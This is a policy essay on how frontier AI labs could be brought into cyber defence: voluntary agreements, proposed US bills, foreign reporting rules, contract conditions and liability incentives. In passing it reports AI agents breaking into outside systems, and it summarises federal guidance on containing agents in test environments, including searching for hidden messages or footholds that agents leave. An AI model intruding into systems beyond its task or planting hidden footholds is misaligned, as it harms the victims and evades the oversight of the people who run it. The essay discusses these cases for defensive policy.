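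Nearly 100 utilities had contacted the centre by late November, and the first were already being monitored. This quick start suggests that small utilities will accept help when it is free and comes through an association they know. But 100 is only about 0.2% of small and rural systems, and some of those utilities may not be receiving the service yet. The centre also hasn't shown whether its monitoring stops attacks, and someone still has to pay for it. Volunteers with other jobs may be hard to find when a dozen states need them in the same week. They could help a lot by making equipment lists before an attack, since this takes only hours per utility and can be scheduled around their jobs.

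### Could AI do the work itself?

AI tools could do much of the monitoring. A utility without security staff can already improve its monitoring of controllers and remote access tools cheaply, according to Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?*. An AI system could read the resulting logs overnight, compare new alerts with the equipment list and phone the right person. It would cost less than five employees, but someone would still have to take its calls and maintain it.

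Letting the AI install updates on a pump controller would be much riskier, because a bad update could stop a pump or make it run when it should not. Even in OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, where experts test patches first, maintainers did not accept all of them. A water plant cannot test updates on equipment that is supplying customers, and the town might have no spare controller to test on.

Disconnection is a better first job for an automated system, because a person can reverse it. If a tool detects signs of an intruder on Friday night, it could cut the controller's internet link while the pump keeps running on its local settings. False alarms would send somebody to the pump station for nothing, and an attacker might trigger them deliberately to wear out the staff. The utility should first rehearse the disconnection on a weekday, with the contractor present, to make sure that the pump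 keeps running without the link.

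## Should taking part be compulsory?

The law should at least require frontier labs to warn the victim when one of their agents breaks into somebody's systems, report serious incidents to the government, and let outsiders test their most capable models. Early access for defenders and candid talks about new threats work better when companies join by choice. US federal law now imposes almost none of these duties on labs. EO 14409 rules out licences for AI models, and CIRCIA, the incident reporting law, applies to the organisation that is attacked.

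### The case for leaving it voluntary

On October 1, 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the voluntary approach at a Washington Post event. He said that once the government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse. He thought this would slow innovation at a time when the United States leads China. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) also reports that he saw coordination improving between industry and government and among companies.

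Trust is part of this case. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works through agreements with the labs. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Sen. Budd's office says these partnerships have helped make the centre's experts a trusted resource for AI companies. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, the centre has completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes hand over versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. A lab that feared a penalty might give testers only what the law required. However, the number of assessments doesn't show what the testers found or whether any lab changed a model as a result.

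The length of a government review also matters because leading labs release models often. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's releases at 49 days in 2026. A 30-day review takes up about 60% of that gap. The 90-day review in the May draft of EO 14409 would have been longer than the gap, so a lab could have had its next model ready before the government finished reviewing the last one. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying releases.

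Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish alone doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months it might take to write a rule. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, warned against writing rules and "freezing them in place", in comments published by Capitol Releases. He would rather have independent verifiers compete to check AI systems and be held accountable for the results.

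The risk that rules will become outdated is a good argument against putting technical tests into a statute, but a weaker one against all duties. A duty to warn the victim within 72 hours will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. Congress could set simple duties and let an agency update the technical details.

Cairncross's evidence that cooperation is working is also weak. He said engineering work to track what AI systems do had increased "by an order of magnitude" since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but he gave no figures. Labs did this work after a very public failure, so it shows little about what they would do without one.

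### A voluntary standard for test environments

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published joint guidance on how labs should secure the environments in which they test AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. The agencies recommend that labs:

- build technical limits into the test environment and watch it with tools outside the model's control;
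- search their systems for hidden messages or footholds that agents may have left;
- avoid relying only on other AI systems to monitor the model;
- decide in advance when to shut down a test, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart work;
- open their controls to independent outside auditors.

The guidance came out about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, while CIRCIA's final rule has already taken more than four years. The agencies can also revise guidance quickly if labs find that part of it does not work.

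No lab has to follow the guidance or tell anyone whether it does, so an operator cannot use the guidance to find out which labs search their systems for leftover agents. The agencies could fix this without a new law by asking each lab to publish which recommendations it follows and why it rejects the others. A lab could still refuse, but customers and reporters would notice.

The White House has since made one recommendation firmer. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The force has no new legal powers, so it is unclear what would happen to a lab that missed the deadline. Labs may comply anyway, because the officials who set the deadline also influence export controls, contracts and prosecutions.

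### What voluntary participation leaves out

Free riding can keep labs from cooperating even when all of them would gain. Suppose there are five labs, and searching records for attackers and warning others costs each lab $10 million a year. Each lab's work saves all five labs $4 million apiece by preventing attacks and scandals. If all five take part, each saves $20 million and is $10 million better off. But a lab that drops out still saves $16 million from the others' work and pays nothing. Each lab therefore does best by leaving the work to the other four, and if they all reason this way, none of them does the searching.

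The numbers in this example are invented, and real labs also care about their reputations and their customers' safety. The labs agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum without any law requiring it. But the example helps explain why a company might ask for a rule that binds it, as OpenAI did with California's SB 53. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and argued that only legislation could require all companies to have independent monitors (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

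A lab that holds back a model for two months so that software makers can repair their code may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Requiring both labs to wait would remove the rival's advantage, at least among companies that US law can reach.

Voluntary testing also lets a lab choose its examiners. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that OpenAI tightly controls who gets access to its unreleased models, and that confidentiality agreements limit what testers may publish. METR is allowed to publish some findings, including those about potentially catastrophic risks. But a tester that depends on a lab's invitation has a reason to avoid upsetting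 the lab, even if its staff are honest.

Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a similar point to Senate leaders on September 16. They welcomed the labs' recent promises of openness but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits.

On October 13 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They want CAISSI and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified private testers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Much of this concerns federal staff and money, and the administration could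 start on it without placing any duty on labs. But a federal laboratory can't test a closed model if the developer won't hand it over.

The two senators wrote again on November 17, asking the Super Intelligence Force for a plan that assigns each agency its responsibilities, sets measurable milestones and specifies the resources and powers needed. They also proposed a national challenge to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting the systems that have it (Senate Commerce Committee (2026)). NIST would develop independent ways to measure the results. The challenge would be a fair test of voluntary cooperation. If the time from discovery to protection has not fallen by an agreed date, the argument for more duties becomes much stronger.

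An approach that is voluntary on paper can also be harder to predict than a law. In August, five Democratic senators objected to the administration's case-by-case treatment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Their letter warns that unpredictable decisions give businesses a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Cairncross fears that officials will start adjusting the rules once Congress passes a law, but the June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that they can do so without one.

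### What the three bills would require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
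| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| When the government can say no | When it finds a model dangerous | Before release, since each advanced model needs approval | Before a lab uses or releases a model that fails federal standards |
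| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for harm that models do to third parties without instructions |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced by members of both parties in July, included incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill drops that provision, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not signed on to it.

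The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations and create emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

For cyber defence, the timing of a check matters as much as its strictness. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during an internal test, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would come earlier, but they could themselves cause an intrusion, because a lab has to run a model to test it. Only rules for the test environment would address that risk directly. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, pushed in August to add containment duties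 to the bill after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The October guidance could be a starting point for such duties.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could help the victims of AI agents more than any licence would. If the final text makes developers strictly liable, a hospital supplier whose records an agent had copied would no longer have to show that somebody at the lab intended the break-in or was careless. The lab would have a strong financial reason to contain its agents, but also a stronger reason to keep quiet about an intrusion that nobody else had noticed, so the liability rule needs to be combined with the reporting duty.

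Neither Hashim and colleagues nor Jacobs's office mentions requiring labs to pass threat indicators to operators, give software makers early access to models, or help repair the flaws their models find. The proposals are mainly about making models safer, so a country could pass all three and a water company could still hear about an attack four days late.

The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect, with most measures beginning 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, most measures would begin in January 2029. A lab that kept releasing models every 49 days would release about 11 in that time.

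Mandatory testing also works only as well as the testing agency's capacity allows, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The paper suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design, provided that Congress funds the testers. An understaffed agency would either delay safe models or approve models without examining them closely.

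*US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have favoured voluntary measures. Even a new Congress would therefore have to persuade the president or override his veto to make participation compulsory. A narrow duty to warn victims would be easier to pass than a licensing system, and labs would find it hard to oppose in public.

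### What other countries require

Other countries already impose several of the duties that Americans are debating, mostly on operators and software makers.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Warn a national authority of a significant incident within 24 hours, report it within 72 hours, and send a final report a month later |
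| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Since September 11, 2026, warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and report within 72 hours. From December 11, 2027, build products securely and provide security updates |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay |
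| Britain, 2018 network security rules | Operators of essential services | Report incidents that significantly disrupt a service within 72 hours |
| China, 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | Report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it |
| Australia, critical infrastructure law | Operators of essential services | Report an attack within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts a service, or within 72 hours if it is less serious |

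#### The European Union

NIS2 started slowly because each member state had to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries that they had not finished. A company with plants in several countries could therefore face the new duties in one and the old ones in another. NIS2 also exempts most small organisations, which spares them paperwork they may not have the staff to do, but authorities hear less about the operators that most need help.

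The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are about three months old, too new for good evidence of their effects. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected to making companies tell government bodies about unpatched flaws within a day, because a leak could help attackers and some agencies might use the flaws for spying. The duty covers only flaws that attackers already use, which limits the danger. It falls on the company that can write the patch, and most volunteer open-source maintainers are exempt.

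The AI Act comes closest to requiring frontier labs to take part in cyber defence. The Commission has been able to enforce it against them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives labs one way to show that they comply. The Act sets no specific deadlines for reporting incidents, but the code gives labs two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

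This combination lets officials revise the code without amending the law, which partly addresses the complaint that rules date quickly. It has not solved the problem of definitions, as the German wiki incident showed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nonetheless describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring labs to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even among governments that disagree about much else.

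#### Britain

Britain relies heavily on expertise and persuasion. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies but doesn't regulate them, and the AI Security Institute needs a lab's agreement to test a closed model. Even so, the institute has produced some of the best public evidence on what AI can do in an attack, including the Zero Energy results, which makes it the strongest example of voluntary testing. That testing depends on labs continuing to find the institute useful.

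Britain is moving towards stricter duties for operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would require a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. It would extend the rules to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also cover incidents that could have a significant impact, whereas the 2018 rules apply only once a service has been affected. An intruder may spend weeks in a power company's network before switching anything off, so some warnings would come much earlier.

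#### China

China's rule shows how compulsory reporting can help attackers. Product makers have to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within 48 hours, usually before a patch exists. Researchers may not publish details early or give them to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, some of which have ties to China's main civilian spy agency.

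Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the rule had probably contributed. The increase suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the hackers were also getting better at finding flaws themselves. The rule does affect how companies behave. In 2021, an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw, to the software's foreign maintainers. The ministry then suspended its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

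The United States should be careful about making it compulsory to report software flaws to Gold Eagle, because the NSA might use the reports for spying. A duty to tell the software's maker would get flaws fixed without this risk.

#### Australia

Australia's 12-hour deadline is one of the strictest for operators, but it does not apply to a lab whose agent breaks into someone else's system. It therefore did not speed up OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal. By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age. If that leads to a new law, the most useful provision would be a deadline for labs to warn victims.

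#### The Paris Call

Countries have also tried a joint voluntary approach. On November 9, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system among the signatories could still be valuable, since an AI agent can cross a border in seconds, but it would have a large gap without two frontier labs and the two leading AI powers.

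### Duties for the largest firms only

A law could exempt small companies by applying only above a certain size. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. A developer needed at least $50 million to count as a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered break-ins that California's law does not.

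Participation could be compulsory only for labs with high revenue, which can afford a reporting team and are few enough for a regulator to know each one well. The drawback is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. The rule would miss a young company with little income that trains a model able to break into networks, and it might cover a large company that sells nothing more dangerous than a customer service chatbot.

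It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do. If the NSA decided that a model was a covered frontier model, its developer could be required to secure test environments and report intrusions, provided that it could challenge the decision. A startup that crossed the threshold could get free help from CAISSI instead of a lighter duty, because a break-in by its agent would do as much harm as one by a larger developer's agent.

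Neither kind of threshold would cover a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights and has no US business. Duties on American labs would still be useful, because labs can monitor their own agents and many of their customers. Operators would need patches and other protections against attackers the labs can't monitor.

### Conditions on government contracts

The government can also make participation a condition of doing business with it. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring large developers to pass a government review of their models' cyberattack and weapons abilities before winning federal contracts, the Miami Herald reported. Agencies could add other conditions, such as following the October guidance or warning victims within 72 hours.

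Contracts are quicker to change than laws, and they don't require Congress to agree on a whole system of AI regulation. The government can also enforce them, since an agency can stop paying a company that breaks its promise. All the largest US labs want federal customers, so a modest condition in federal contracts could cover most frontier AI development in the country.

A lab could still give up the contract if meeting a condition cost more than the contract was worth. Officials might also misuse this power. Insurance Journal reports that the Pentagon moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute about safeguards the company wanted in its contracts, though the NSA kept working with it. Labs would have reason to fear that officials could use a security condition to punish them in an unrelated dispute. Congress or the White House could reduce this fear by publishing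 one short set of conditions for every lab and letting an independent assessor decide whether each lab meets them.

Giving small operators federal money to help them comply would work better than threatening to withhold it. A water utility that loses a grant because it missed a patching deadline will be even less able to meet the next one.

### Protection in return for taking part

Labs may report more if reporting costs them less. Suppose a lab's AI agent breaks into a company's systems and does $5 million of damage that the company hasn't noticed. If the lab reports the break-in, it has to pay the $5 million, whereas if it stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the $5 million and a fine.

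California's law allows a fine of at most $1 million for one violation. If disclosure of an incident would do a company $5 million in damage, that fine makes silence cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 83%. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $5 million if the chance of discovery were 50%, and $45 million if it were 10%. In general, the fine has to be greater than D × (1 − p) / p, where D is the damage and p is the chance of discovery.

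Real decisions involve more than this calculation. Employees may object or talk to the press, and most people at a lab would probably want to warn the victim. But the calculation shows why small fines do little when intrusions are hard to detect, and why audits matter. A lab that has to keep its records and let an outsider search them is much more likely to be found out.

Lawmakers could make reporting less risky for labs as well as penalise those that stay silent. The most generous option would be a safe harbour that frees any participating lab from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour. It argues that liability for severe harm would give the other obligations consequences, though it says that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. A lab with complete immunity could become careless, knowing that its reports would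 protect it from lawsuits, and leave victims to pay for the damage.

A narrower bargain would protect the report without affecting the victim's claim. Under Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024, agencies can use what a company tells the national cyber coordinator to help deal with an incident, but generally not to penalise the company. CIRCIA will protect operators' reports in a similar way. A US law could offer labs the same protection and waive the fine if they warn the victim within 72 hours, preserve their records and help with the clean-up. A lab that hid an intrusion would lose the protection and face a fine large enough that hiding it would not be worth the risk.
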